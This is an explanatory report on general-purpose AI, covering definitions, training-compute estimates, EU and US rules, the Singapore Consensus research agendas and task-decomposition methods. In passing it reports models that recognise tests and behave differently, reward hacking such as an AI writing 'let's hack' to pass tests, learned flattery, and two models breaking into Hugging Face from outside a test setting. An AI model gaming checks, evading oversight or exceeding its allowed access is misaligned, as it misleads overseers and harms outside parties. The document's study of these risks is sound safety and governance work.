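# Research priorities and governance mechanisms for general-purpose AI

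## What general-purpose AI is and how it is developed

General-purpose AI is artificial intelligence that can do, or that people can adapt to do, a wide range of tasks. A single chatbot, for example, can draft letters, write computer code and explain tax forms. Narrow AI, such as a chess engine, does one task or a few closely related ones. Some developers of general-purpose AI aim to build systems that match or exceed people at nearly all intellectual work. In response, researchers are looking for ways to build and test such systems safely, while governments, companies and outside auditors are working out who may build and release them, and on what conditions.

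A general-purpose AI system is a model plus the parts that make it usable. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface and web access (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). A model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called parameters or weights. Training sets those numbers by adjusting them repeatedly over a vast collection of examples.

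### Where "general" begins

There is no agreed test for whether an AI model is general-purpose. Bengio and colleagues include AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules, because researchers can adapt it to several kinds of problem. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret the EU's AI Act, would exclude it by default. The Commission decided that no list of tasks could settle the question, so it chose a rough criterion: a model must have used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations in training and be able to generate language or turn text into images or video. The guidelines allow exceptions both for models that meet this criterion and for models that don't. For example, a speech-transcription model trained with 10²⁴ operations meets it but does not count as general-purpose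 under the Act, because it can only transcribe. Classification therefore still depends on what counts as a "wide range of distinct tasks", which the criterion does not settle.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Which models qualify changes as the technology advances, and laws usually define the term by a threshold of training compute, the total number of operations used in training. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability.

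Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a stronger concept than general-purpose AI. It means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Definitions differ, and whether a system counts as AGI can depend on which one is used. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes a well-educated adult as the standard. It divides human cognition into ten abilities, adapts the tests that psychologists give to people, and lets each ability contribute up to 10% of a total score. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information.

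OpenAI's charter uses an economic standard, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could meet this definition without meeting that of Hendrycks and colleagues. For example, a system with no lasting memory of its own might still do most paid work if other software kept notes for it. The reverse is also possible, because a system with every ability of an educated adult might know no more surgery or contract law than that adult does. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and say that they measure human-level AI, not "economy-level AI".

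Even under a single definition of AGI, a system's overall score depends on how its ability scores are averaged. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that a plain average lets strength in one ability hide the lack of another, and proposes a family of averages that penalise imbalance to increasing degrees. One well-known example is the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, so GPT-5's zero for memory storage would reduce its overall score from 57% to 0%. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects human cognition as a yardstick altogether, arguing that it is not general either, and proposes measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks.

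A large contract once depended on the definition of AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces a term under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. The definition in OpenAI's charter gave no way to tell when that had happened. According to press reports from 2024, the companies had agreed to treat AGI as the ability to generate about $100 billion in profit. In October 2025 they gave the decision to an independent expert panel. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would run "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison reads as the end of the clause. The two companies had strong reasons to find a workable test, but they ended up removing the term from their agreement. A legislature that made legal duties depend on AGI would probably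 have the same trouble, whereas training compute, despite its faults, can at least be measured.

### How to estimate training compute

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training the model predicts each next token, and an algorithm then works backwards from the error to find how each parameter should change. The prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward step takes about four. That gives the usual approximation:

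training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, so a model with 10¹¹ (100 billion) parameters and 2 × 10¹³ (20 trillion) training tokens needs 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. A model with ten times the parameters and the same data needs 1.2 × 10²⁶.

The European Commission describes a second method, which multiplies the number of chips by the time they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed actually used. One of its worked examples uses the H100, a common chip in AI data centres with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. The example assumes half utilisation, so each chip performs about 495 trillion operations per second. At that rate, the smaller example model would take about 6.7 million chip-hours, or four weeks on 10,000 chips. The larger would need 100,000 chips for the same time.

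The approximation suits models that use every parameter to process every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so using the total parameter count overestimates their training compute. Developers may also generate artificial training data. Under the Commission's rules, the compute used to generate this data counts even if the developer discards most of it, unless the data is public. Compute for testing the model does not count, and neither does the compute used to train the "teacher" model in distillation, where a smaller "student" model learns by imitating the teacher's outputs. Excluding the teacher's compute leaves a gap in the rules, because a student can gain much of its teacher's ability while its own counted compute remains modest.

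The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for capability and accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%. EU law presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations are among the most capable, and an error of that size means the smaller example model could be on either side of the threshold.

### What the models can do, and how they can cause harm

By late 2026 the best models can often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. In February, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out a series of steps with little supervision, could reliably complete coding tasks about half an hour long. Performance remains uneven, and Casper and Mindermann describe a persistent gap between agents' benchmark scores and their reliability at real work.

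Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm. Criminals use models to commit fraud and break into computer networks. Several developers told the Singapore group that their tests can no longer rule out a high risk of models helping people with biological weapons.

A malfunction occurs when a system fails to operate as its developer or user intended, though no one meant harm. For example, a model may state a falsehood as fact, or an agent may delete files it should have left alone.

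Loss of control is the extreme case, in which one or more systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues classify it as a malfunction, but it deserves separate treatment because the usual remedy, noticing the malfunction and switching the system off, has failed.

### One model from plan to release

Suppose a company decides to build the smaller of the two example models. It settles the number of parameters and the amount of data, and reserves chips months ahead. Before training starts, it therefore knows roughly how much compute the model will need, which is why the EU can require notice at this stage. The company should also have a safety framework, a document that says how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, usually by naming danger signs and the precautions each one triggers. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks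 in 2025. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington think tank, found that the duty to write and publish one recurs across US state bills and the EU's code of practice. A plan goes wrong most easily when a fixed launch date leaves no time to act on a bad test result. The company's board can change that date, and a cloud provider could refuse to supply the chips.

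Next the company collects and filters its training data. Careless filtering leaves in private records, abusive images or instructions for making pathogens. Only the developer is well placed to catch this material, and it is worth catching early because, in Casper and Mindermann's judgment, data filtering is currently the safeguard hardest to remove from an open-weight model after release.

Next comes pre-training, a long run in which the model learns general patterns from the data. The model can develop abilities that nobody predicted. Thieves may also try to copy the weights, which are from this point the developer's most valuable asset. The developer can pause the run to test a partly trained version, and the data centre's operator could in principle stop the run. In post-training, the developer turns the resulting "base model" into a usable product. It trains the model further on selected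 examples and uses reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The danger is that training may reward the wrong behaviour. If human raters prefer agreeable answers, for example, the model can learn to flatter people and endorse their mistakes. The developer's staff are again the main check, since they alternate between training and testing at this stage.

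Before releasing a model, the company runs capability evaluations, which test what the model can do, especially whether it can do anything dangerous. A test can miss an ability, and Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over. Testing can also cause damage. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that OpenAI confirmed two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July from outside their test environment. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

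In the United States, testing by the government before a model's release is voluntary, and five leading companies have agreed to let a federal centre do it. In the EU it can be compulsory. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine their providers. The unit that would evaluate the models had 36 staff a few days before that date, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

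Companies often use a model internally before releasing it to the public. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* predicts that within a few years, AI doing AI research will set the pace of progress. A flaw in a model that writes training code or checks other models could then pass into its successors. Casper and Mindermann note that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, which may make the oversight hard for staff to verify. Those staff, including whistleblowers, are nearly the only people in a position to object. EU law covers some internal use. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats it as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

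How a company releases a model determines who can restrict its use later. If the company keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, it can block a criminal's account, add a filter or withdraw the model, and a regulator can order it to do so. It can also start with a limited release, as Anthropic did with its Mythos model in April 2026, after the model had found thousands of software vulnerabilities without human guidance. Once a company publishes the weights, it cannot recall them, and other people can remove the safeguards fairly easily.

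Development continues after release. The company updates the model, and customers fine-tune it (train it further on their own data) or connect it to tools. Any of these changes can make earlier test results invalid. Under the European Commission's interpretation, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the smaller example model, that threshold is 4 × 10²⁴ operations, far more than anyone needs to remove its safeguards. The rule spares thousands of small firms from paperwork, but it leaves few remedies for a harmful modification of an open-weight model beyond criminal law and hosting sites that might take the copy down.

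### Why research and governance need each other

To license something, an authority needs a test for deciding whether to permit it. In spring 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said that White House officials were studying an order under which powerful models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". No method exists for proving that a frontier model is safe. According to CSIS, the order issued in June set up only a voluntary scheme for early government access. Politics had a good deal to do with that outcome, but a mandatory scheme would also have needed a standard for models to meet. Casper and Mindermann describe the auditing of AI systems as still immature, so research is needed to develop better tests.

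Research also depends on governance. Outside scientists can test a closed model only if its developer gives them access, voluntarily or because a law requires it. Casper and Mindermann observe that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will achieve little unless developers have strong incentives to use them.

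## How research priorities for safe AI are chosen

A research agenda is a published list of problems that its authors want other people to work on, usually with reasons for each. Nobody has to follow it, so its effect depends on whether funders copy its topics into calls for proposals, laboratories hire people to work on its problems, or regulators put its questions to developers. It is hard to tell how much of this would have happened without the agenda, because the people who write agendas often also run laboratories and advise funders.

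### Early agendas

In 2008, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) commissioned a study of AI's long-term effects on society, but most academics avoided the subject. AAAI's report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025) explains that overpromising had damaged AI's reputation, so researchers learned not to speculate and left the distant future to philosophers and other outsiders.

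In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Thousands of people signed it, including many prominent AI researchers. The letter came with a longer list of topics by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark, ranging from labour economics to proofs that software meets its specification. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million the same month, and in July it awarded about $7 million to 37 projects.

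"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, was narrower and easier to act on. The paper describes five ways a cleaning robot could go wrong. The robot might knock over a vase because that is the quickest route, or cover up a mess so that it no longer sees one, an example of "reward hacking". It might need more human feedback than anyone has time to give. It might try a wet mop on an electrical socket, or apply habits learned in an office to a factory floor.

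A year later Amodei and one of his co-authors, Paul Christiano, helped develop a way to train AI systems on people's comparisons of the systems' behaviour. Developers still use methods derived from it in post-training, but reward hacking remains unsolved. Casper and Mindermann describe a recent AI system that wrote "let's hack" as it found programs that passed the tests without solving the intended problems.

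### The one-third proposal and the money

In May 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 co-authors called in *Science* for large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1 to 3% of AI publications dealt with safety. The proposal gave campaigners a target to cite, but no major developer has publicly adopted it as a rule. Two years later, Casper and Mindermann found that investment in capabilities was still outpacing safety efforts. In their introduction, they call for more public and private money but do not specify a share.

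Checking the target against real budgets would be difficult even if companies disclosed them, because there is no agreed rule for what counts as safety spending. Training that makes a chatbot follow instructions reduces some harms and also makes the product easier to sell. A company that counted such training would report spending a far larger share of its budget on safety than one that counted only work with no commercial use.

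OpenAI came closest to a public commitment of this kind in July 2023, when it promised a new "superalignment" team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 after its two leaders left, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received that share. The episode suggests that a voluntary pledge means little unless someone outside the company can check whether it is kept.

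Public money is easier to trace. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, runs a grant programme called the Alignment Project. It opened in July 2025 with £15 million and had about £27 million by February 2026, some of it from AI companies. Casper and Mindermann expect this year's investment in AI to exceed the GDP of a top-30 national economy, which means hundreds of billions of dollars. These two figures don't give the ratio that Bengio and his co-authors had in mind, because much of the investment pays for data centres and the Alignment Project is only one of several safety programmes. But total safety funding could be many times larger than this programme and still be a tiny fraction of AI investment.

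### How the Singapore Consensus came about

The Singapore Consensus came out of a meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries, held in Singapore on 26 April 2025. Contributors included staff of rival companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, academics from the United States, China and elsewhere, and officials from the EU's AI Office and the British, Japanese and Korean AI institutes. They took part as individuals and did not commit their employers to anything.

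*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) began as a consultation draft prepared by a planning committee of eight academics. The draft drew on the International AI Safety Report and 13 other agendas, including a priority list for a British grant programme, Anthropic's recommended research directions and the one-third paper. The committee sent it to all participants, who commented over several rounds, in writing and in person. The final text appeared on 8 May, 12 days after the meeting.

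The published account mentions no vote and no procedure for recording dissent. A process like this works well for finding problems that nobody minds including, but it is much less useful for deciding what a funder should drop, since a participant who cares about audits and another who cares about training data can both support a list that contains both. The committee also left out research on AI policy, where participants would probably have disagreed more sharply.

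Six of the committee's eight members had already co-written the one-third paper, and Russell and Tegmark had written the 2015 list, so the members' agreement with one another is weak evidence. The acceptance of the result by people from competing companies and from both the United States and China is stronger evidence.

The priorities were chosen partly because they are what Tegmark and colleagues call "areas of mutual interest", meaning work that a developer can share with rivals at little disadvantage to itself. They compare this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on safety information. Shared filters that remove bioweapon protocols from training data are a good example from AI, because no developer benefits from having that material.

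### Risk assessment, development and control

The 2025 text sorts research into three areas. One of these, risk assessment, estimates how likely and how severe a harm is, so that a developer or regulator can decide whether it crosses a threshold that requires action. The work includes testing models for dangerous capabilities, studying their effects on real users and building secure facilities where outside auditors can examine a model without being able to steal it.

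The text describes development, the making of the system, using four steps from safety engineering. Engineers write a specification, check that it captures what people need (validation), build the system, and check that the system meets the specification (verification). A system can pass one check and fail the other. For example, if a company specifies that pupils should rate its homework tutor highly, a tutor that praises wrong answers might pass verification with excellent ratings but would fail validation, because pupils need to learn. Design ideas in this area include splitting large tasks into smaller ones and limiting a system's autonomy or generality.

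Control means monitoring a system after deployment and intervening when it misbehaves. Whether a safeguard counts as control or development depends on what one includes in the system. For example, a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons is a control if the system is defined as the language model alone, but part of development if the system includes the filter.

The reason for working on all three areas is defence in depth. Every safeguard misses some problems, so a developer should use several in the hope that one catches what another misses. This is less effective when safeguards share a flaw. For example, a model that can detect when someone is testing it could mislead both the team that assesses it before release and the team that monitors it afterwards.

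### What the 2026 edition changed

A second meeting took place on 18 and 19 May 2026, with participants from 13 countries, and the new edition followed in July. The steering committee grew to 14 members and added Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers.

The largest change to the structure is a fourth area, societal resilience, which means preparing society to withstand failures and misuse that get past the other safeguards. In 2025 it was a subheading under control. Casper and Mindermann say it was promoted because growing numbers of incidents showed that prevention had not been enough. The new area includes faster repair of software flaws, shared reporting of incidents, and ways to identify AI agents and trace what they do. Metrology, the science of making measurements precise and repeatable, no longer has its own heading, as it did in 2025, which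 is a pity because legal thresholds depend on good measurement.

The 2026 edition also rearranges the research by policy area, so an official responsible for child safety, for example, can find the relevant work. Casper and Mindermann distinguish seven areas.

| Policy area | Main difficulty | Examples of research |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Defence has to move ahead of attack | Harder tests of hacking ability; tools that help defenders repair flaws sooner |
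| Biological and chemical security | Keeping weapons skills away from novices | "Uplift" studies, which compare people who have a model's help with people who don't; screening of DNA orders |
| Child safety and image-based abuse | Standards and adoption lag behind the science | Shared filters for training data; safeguards that survive fine-tuning |
| Mental health and consumer protection | Detecting harm to vulnerable users early | Gradual trials like those for medicines; ways to measure flattery |
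| AI agents in the economy | Poor reliability and security hold back adoption | Defences against hidden instructions that hijack an agent |
| Open-weight models | Release is irreversible and safeguards come off easily | Retraining a model for harm before release, to find the worst case |
| Loss of control | Developers increasingly hand oversight to AI | Tests that still work when a model recognises them; ways to verify AI overseers |

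The middle column is the most useful for funders because it separates problems that need new science from problems that need something else. The science of child safety is comparatively mature, so a government would probably achieve more by making companies adopt existing filters than by paying for another study. For loss of control, reliable methods do not exist yet, so no rule can require them. Casper and Mindermann leave the hardest choice, how to rank the seven areas, to the reader.

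The main report lists what researchers still need to find out, while a companion report on AI agents groups what developers already do under ten principles. Three concern design (least privilege, traceable identity and auditability), three concern testing and deployment (validated deployment, adversarial resilience and multi-agent stability), and four apply while the agent is running (runtime assurance, interruptibility, legibility and human oversight).

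Under least privilege, an agent that pays a company's invoices can approve a payment but cannot change a supplier's bank details. Traceable identity lets the bank see which agent sent an instruction and on whose behalf. Auditability means the company keeps a record it can examine later, and interruptibility means an employee can stop the agent halfway through a batch of payments.

The evidence behind the principles is uneven. Some can be applied with established tools, but the behaviour of many agents acting together is still a research problem. Responsibility is divided among model developers, the businesses that deploy agents, cloud providers and open-source projects, and Casper and Mindermann conclude that none of them can make agents safe alone. For example, a regulator that questioned only the developer would miss a company that had given the agent too much access.

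It is too early to say how much the Consensus has changed. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, officials from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority hope that it will give countries a shared research roadmap and a common language, and encourage universities to take up safety research. These hopes are reasonable, but they are not evidence of change. Good evidence would be a grant programme or a regulator's test created because of the Consensus.

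### What a wider survey of researchers found

AAAI instead used a panel of 24 researchers, who wrote chapters on 17 topics between summer 2024 and spring 2025 and surveyed the wider community on the same topics. Of the 475 respondents, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% gave corporate research. About 20% were students, and 53% came from North America. CCC, a US computing research body, based *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025) on roundtables that its task force held with AI researchers in March 2025. The task force's conclusions were its own and did not bind the people it had consulted.

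In the best-known result of the AAAI survey, 76% of respondents considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield artificial general intelligence (AGI), as van der Weij notes in an online post, *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. The question covered all current approaches, but the headline of The Decoder's article, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, mentioned only language models. The article lists weaknesses that the panel saw in existing systems, including poor long-term planning and an inability to keep learning. GPT-5's later score of zero for long-term memory storage is consistent with that inability to keep learning.

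There are two reasons to treat the 76% with caution. First, respondents chose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI, so the AGI figures may describe a self-selected part of the 475. Second, the answers are old for this field. "Current AI approaches" meant those of early 2025 at the latest, and models have since solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. These results don't prove the majority wrong, because developers have changed their methods as well as the scale of their models, but the figure is a poor guide to what today's methods can achieve.

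Van der Weij also reports that 77% of the survey's respondents gave priority to AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, while 23% gave priority to the direct pursuit of AGI. Even so, according to RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025), most respondents either opposed halting AGI research until full control was possible or thought that nobody could enforce a halt.

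On ethics and safety, the most pressing challenges were misinformation (75%), privacy (59%) and responsibility (49%). Most of the percentages in that chapter are exact fractions of 160, so only about a third of the sample seems to have answered these questions. Even so, the results differ sharply from Singapore's seven policy areas of 2026, which include neither misinformation nor privacy. AAAI's panel describes a long-standing divide, which it considers artificial, between researchers concerned with immediate harms and those concerned with future catastrophes, and 56% of respondents wanted the two groups to coordinate more. Until they do, an agenda's priorities will depend a good deal on which group the organisers invite.

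### Alignment first or resilience first

Many researchers put alignment, the effort to make AI behave as people intend, first because they think a well-behaved model removes the danger at its source. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) instead call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and say it "must become central", with alignment as only one part of a broad portfolio. They also announce a new research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab.

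The argument starts from the expectation that capabilities will keep improving quickly and that highly capable models will stay widely available. If so, other models will remain in circulation even if careful developers align their own, and efforts to keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands will sometimes fail. Society then needs defences that work regardless of who has the model.

Kapoor and colleagues expect the pace of human and organisational change to limit the speed of AI's effects more than AI capability does, a view that Narayanan and Kapoor developed in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* in 2025. For example, AI may find new drugs faster while clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues criticise both people who assume that superintelligence will remove such obstacles and people who point to the obstacles without trying to reduce them. They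 would study how to speed up trials and reform the institutions that run them. A 23-member coalition supported a related argument in Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, which describes AI capability as advancing far faster than the institutions that have to govern it.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the 2025 essay, argues that alignment and governance are both urgent. The best argument for putting alignment first is that people may be unable to recover after a loss of control. Repairing software, screening DNA orders and responding to incidents all require people who can still act, so resilience may come too late in the worst case.

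Much depends on whether AI can soon automate AI research, as OpenAI expects it to within a few years. If it can, progress might outrun any institution's ability to adapt. Kapoor and colleagues take the possibility seriously but see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first evaluation, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by frontier agents. This is useful evidence, but producing a good paper alone is a high bar. Agents that could not do so might still speed up a laboratory considerably by writing code and running experiments while people choose the questions.

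The argument that slow institutional adoption of AI gives society time to prepare is weaker for misuse, because a criminal can start using AI immediately even though a hospital may need years to adopt it. Casper and Mindermann report that new models abruptly raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. That strengthens the case for resilience, but it also undermines the idea that society has plenty of time to build it.

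Alignment and resilience work compete for money less than they might seem to. Developers have the access and staff to do alignment research, and a commercial reason to want models that follow instructions. No developer earns much by repairing a hospital's software or screening another company's DNA orders, so public funders have good reason to put resilience first. They should still pay for some alignment work, particularly independent checking, which developers have little incentive to fund. They should increase alignment's share if later evaluations show agents doing open-ended research well.

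## Splitting large tasks into smaller ones

Task decomposition means splitting a task into smaller ones that people or AI systems can do, and often check, separately. Developers use it to extend a model's abilities, because a model that loses track of a long task may still manage each part. Safety researchers value it because people may be able to inspect small steps even when they could not judge the finished work.

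*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of comparing two designs for a public transit system. Nobody can tell from a finished recommendation whether it is right, and it would take about ten years to see how the chosen design performs. A developer could instead train the AI on something easier to measure, such as users' satisfaction, but it might then learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings. Splitting the question can produce smaller ones that people are able to check. For example, an engineer who cannot say which design is better can still check an estimate of construction costs against similar projects.

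### How a system splits a task

A full procedure has six steps. For the transit comparison, they might go as follows.

1. Decide whether to split. Splitting takes time and can lose information, so the system should do short or simple tasks directly.
2. Write the subtasks, each with its inputs and expected output. "Estimate each design's maintenance costs over 30 years from these plans" is a usable subtask, while "look into costs" is not.
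3. Arrange the subtasks in a dependency graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one subtask to another means that the second needs the first one's result. The forecast of passenger numbers has to come before the estimate of fare income, but the estimate of construction costs can proceed at the same time.
4. Assign each subtask to a model, a software tool or a person.
5. Execute the subtasks in an order that the graph allows, and combine the results.
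6. Replan if something fails. If nobody has ever built a comparable line, for example, the system may need a different way to estimate costs, since trying the same subtask again won't help.

Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *EFFGEN*, a framework for running agents on small language models, define decomposition formally. Their operator D takes a request q and returns a set of subtasks and a graph:

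D(q) = ({q₁, …, qₙ}, G), with G = (V, E) and V = {q₁, …, qₙ}

V is the set of subtasks and E is the set of arrows. An arrow (qᵢ, qⱼ) in E means that qⱼ depends on the result of qᵢ. With no arrows, all the subtasks can run at once. If the arrows form a chain, each subtask has to wait for the one before it. Many requests produce a mixture, in which some groups of subtasks run in parallel and others wait.

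Before it starts work, the system decides whether to split the request. It scores the request from 0 to 10 on five features and takes a weighted average. The number of requirements counts for 25%, length for 15%, and the fields of knowledge, the tools needed and the depth of reasoning for 20% each. The system splits the request if the average is 7 or higher. Suppose a request is 60 words long (a score of 6), has four requirements (8), spans three fields (7.5), scores 8 for tools and asks for a comparison (7 for depth of reasoning). The average is 0.15 × 6 + 0.25 × 8 + 0.2 × 7.5 + 0.2 × 8 + 0.2 × 7 = 7.4, so the system splits it. The method takes little computation, but it depends on how the user words the request, so a hard task stated briefly, such as "Prove the Riemann hypothesis", would score far below 7.

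Srivastava and colleagues measured the benefit of decomposition by turning it off. Average accuracy on 13 benchmarks fell from 47.4% to 44.1% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and from 71.0% to 65.5% for one with 32 billion. These gains from decomposition are useful but modest. The larger model may have gained more because each model writes its own subtasks, and a stronger model probably writes better ones.

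### Planning a whole project

A research project needs a plan before anyone can write good subtasks. *Project2Task* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner that turns a project description into several tasks for AI research agents. The planner lists the project's possible contributions and builds a graph with arrows between those that depend on one another. It then compares four ways to group them: separate parallel tasks, a sequence, parallel tasks that feed a final one, or a shared foundation with branches. Each grouping implies a pattern of arrows, and the planner picks the one whose pattern best fits the graph.

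Every task then gets a "contract" stating what it must cover, what it must leave to other tasks, what it should produce and which results it needs first. In one project, the original description asked for a "lightweight" way to classify sensor data. The contract turned this into a requirement for at least 30% fewer parameters than a standard model, and limited training to a single graphics chip.

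Xu and colleagues tried the planner on ten projects, which it split into about 30 tasks. A language model graded each project's resulting papers out of 10 for qualities such as coherence and coverage. The average was 4.58 when the agents received only the project description, 5.31 when they received the planner's task titles, and 7.15 when they received the full contracts. Over 70% of the improvement therefore came from the detail in the contracts, with the rest coming from the split itself. The grouping also mattered, since the planner's second choice scored 6.48.

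A second test measured the accuracy of the methods that the agents designed. The average rose from 0.536 to 0.759 with contracts, but about 80% of that gain came from three projects in which agents without contracts produced no valid result and scored zero. On the other seven, the average rose from 0.766 to 0.830. Accuracy fell on two projects, from 0.975 to 0.954 on one and from 0.747 to 0.542 on the other. Xu and colleagues suggest that the contract for the project with the larger drop may have constrained the agent too tightly. Ten projects are too few to support firm conclusions, and human graders might have disagreed with the model.

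Replanning is the least developed part of both systems. Srivastava and colleagues' main published procedure does not include it. Xu and colleagues' planner repairs its plan only before work begins, though they suggest that future versions should use feedback from the agents doing the work.

### Iterated amplification

Iterated amplification uses decomposition to train a model on questions that people cannot answer or judge alone. In OpenAI's announcement of the method, Christiano and Amodei describe this as "indirect supervision". A person, H, breaks a question into subquestions. Copies of the current model, X, answer the subquestions, and H combines their answers. Christiano and colleagues call this combination of H and the copies Amplify(X). X then learns to predict Amplify(X)'s answers, so its copies answer subquestions better in the next round.

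At the start the model answers at random, so it can learn only from questions that the person can answer alone. Once it has learned those, the person can use it to answer slightly harder questions, and the model learns those too. Asking a person to split every question would take too long, so a second model learns to imitate how the person writes subquestions and combines answers, and then produces most of the training data.

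Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial problems. In one, a fixed rule moves each of 64 items to a new position, and the model has to predict where an item ends up after many applications of the rule. To find an item's position after ten applications, the system splits the question in two. It first finds the position after five applications, then finds where five more would move an item from there. The model learned all five problems almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, although each question took about twice as much computation. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

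This was good evidence that a model can learn from its own assisted answers without its errors compounding. But a hand-written program split the tasks in place of a person, and Christiano and colleagues say the experiments give no evidence on whether people can split interesting real tasks. The method relies on the assumption that a person with several copies of the model can do better than one copy. The team need not be efficient, because the model could still learn from ten copies that together did only 10% better than one.

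The finished model is harder to inspect than the training process because it answers in one go and may use a method quite unlike H's. Decomposition therefore influences what the model learns but leaves no chain of steps for a user to check later. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which a person, helped by the current model, periodically examines that model during training.

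### Factored cognition

Factored cognition breaks thinking into pieces so small that someone who sees only one piece can do or check it, and it keeps these steps visible when the system is in use. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, first asked people to solve whole problems this way, then in 2019 moved to the narrower task of evaluating an expert's work.

Ought (2020) tested whether people could judge a claim about a film review without reading the review. An expert read the review, wrote a claim that was either very likely true or very likely false, and supported it with subclaims and quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine the claim. Each judge then saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

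People who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With arguments averaging about four steps, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and only 1 of 25 false ones. This is encouraging because a safety method should above all avoid accepting false claims. But Ought chose the pass mark after seeing the results, and under two other settings only 60% of the accepted claims were true. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step, so whether a claim was accepted could depend on who judged it.

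A later paper, *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), applied the idea to language models that answer questions about scientific papers. A developer starts with a simple split of the task, compares the model's answers with known correct ones, finds the step that failed and splits it further. In one application this raised accuracy from 38% to 69%. The method works well for improving a product, but it needs correct answers, which are missing for questions that nobody can yet judge.

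### How errors accumulate

Splitting a task also creates more chances for error. If a task has s steps, each step independently succeeds with probability p, and a single error ruins the result, then the whole task succeeds with probability pˢ. At 99% per step, a 100-step task succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and a 1,000-step task about 0.004% of the time.

EleutherAI, an open research group, saw the same pattern in an early test of GPT-3 on nested arithmetic. Splitting the problems into steps improved accuracy at every level of nesting, but errors still accumulated. When the model worked step by step, its accuracy was 66% on the simplest problems, 39% with a second level of nesting and 17% with a third, compared with 15%, 4% and 2% when it had to give the answer directly.

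### Voting on every step

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo et al., 2025) describes a system that reduces these errors by voting. At each step, the system asks a large language model (LLM) the same small question repeatedly until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.

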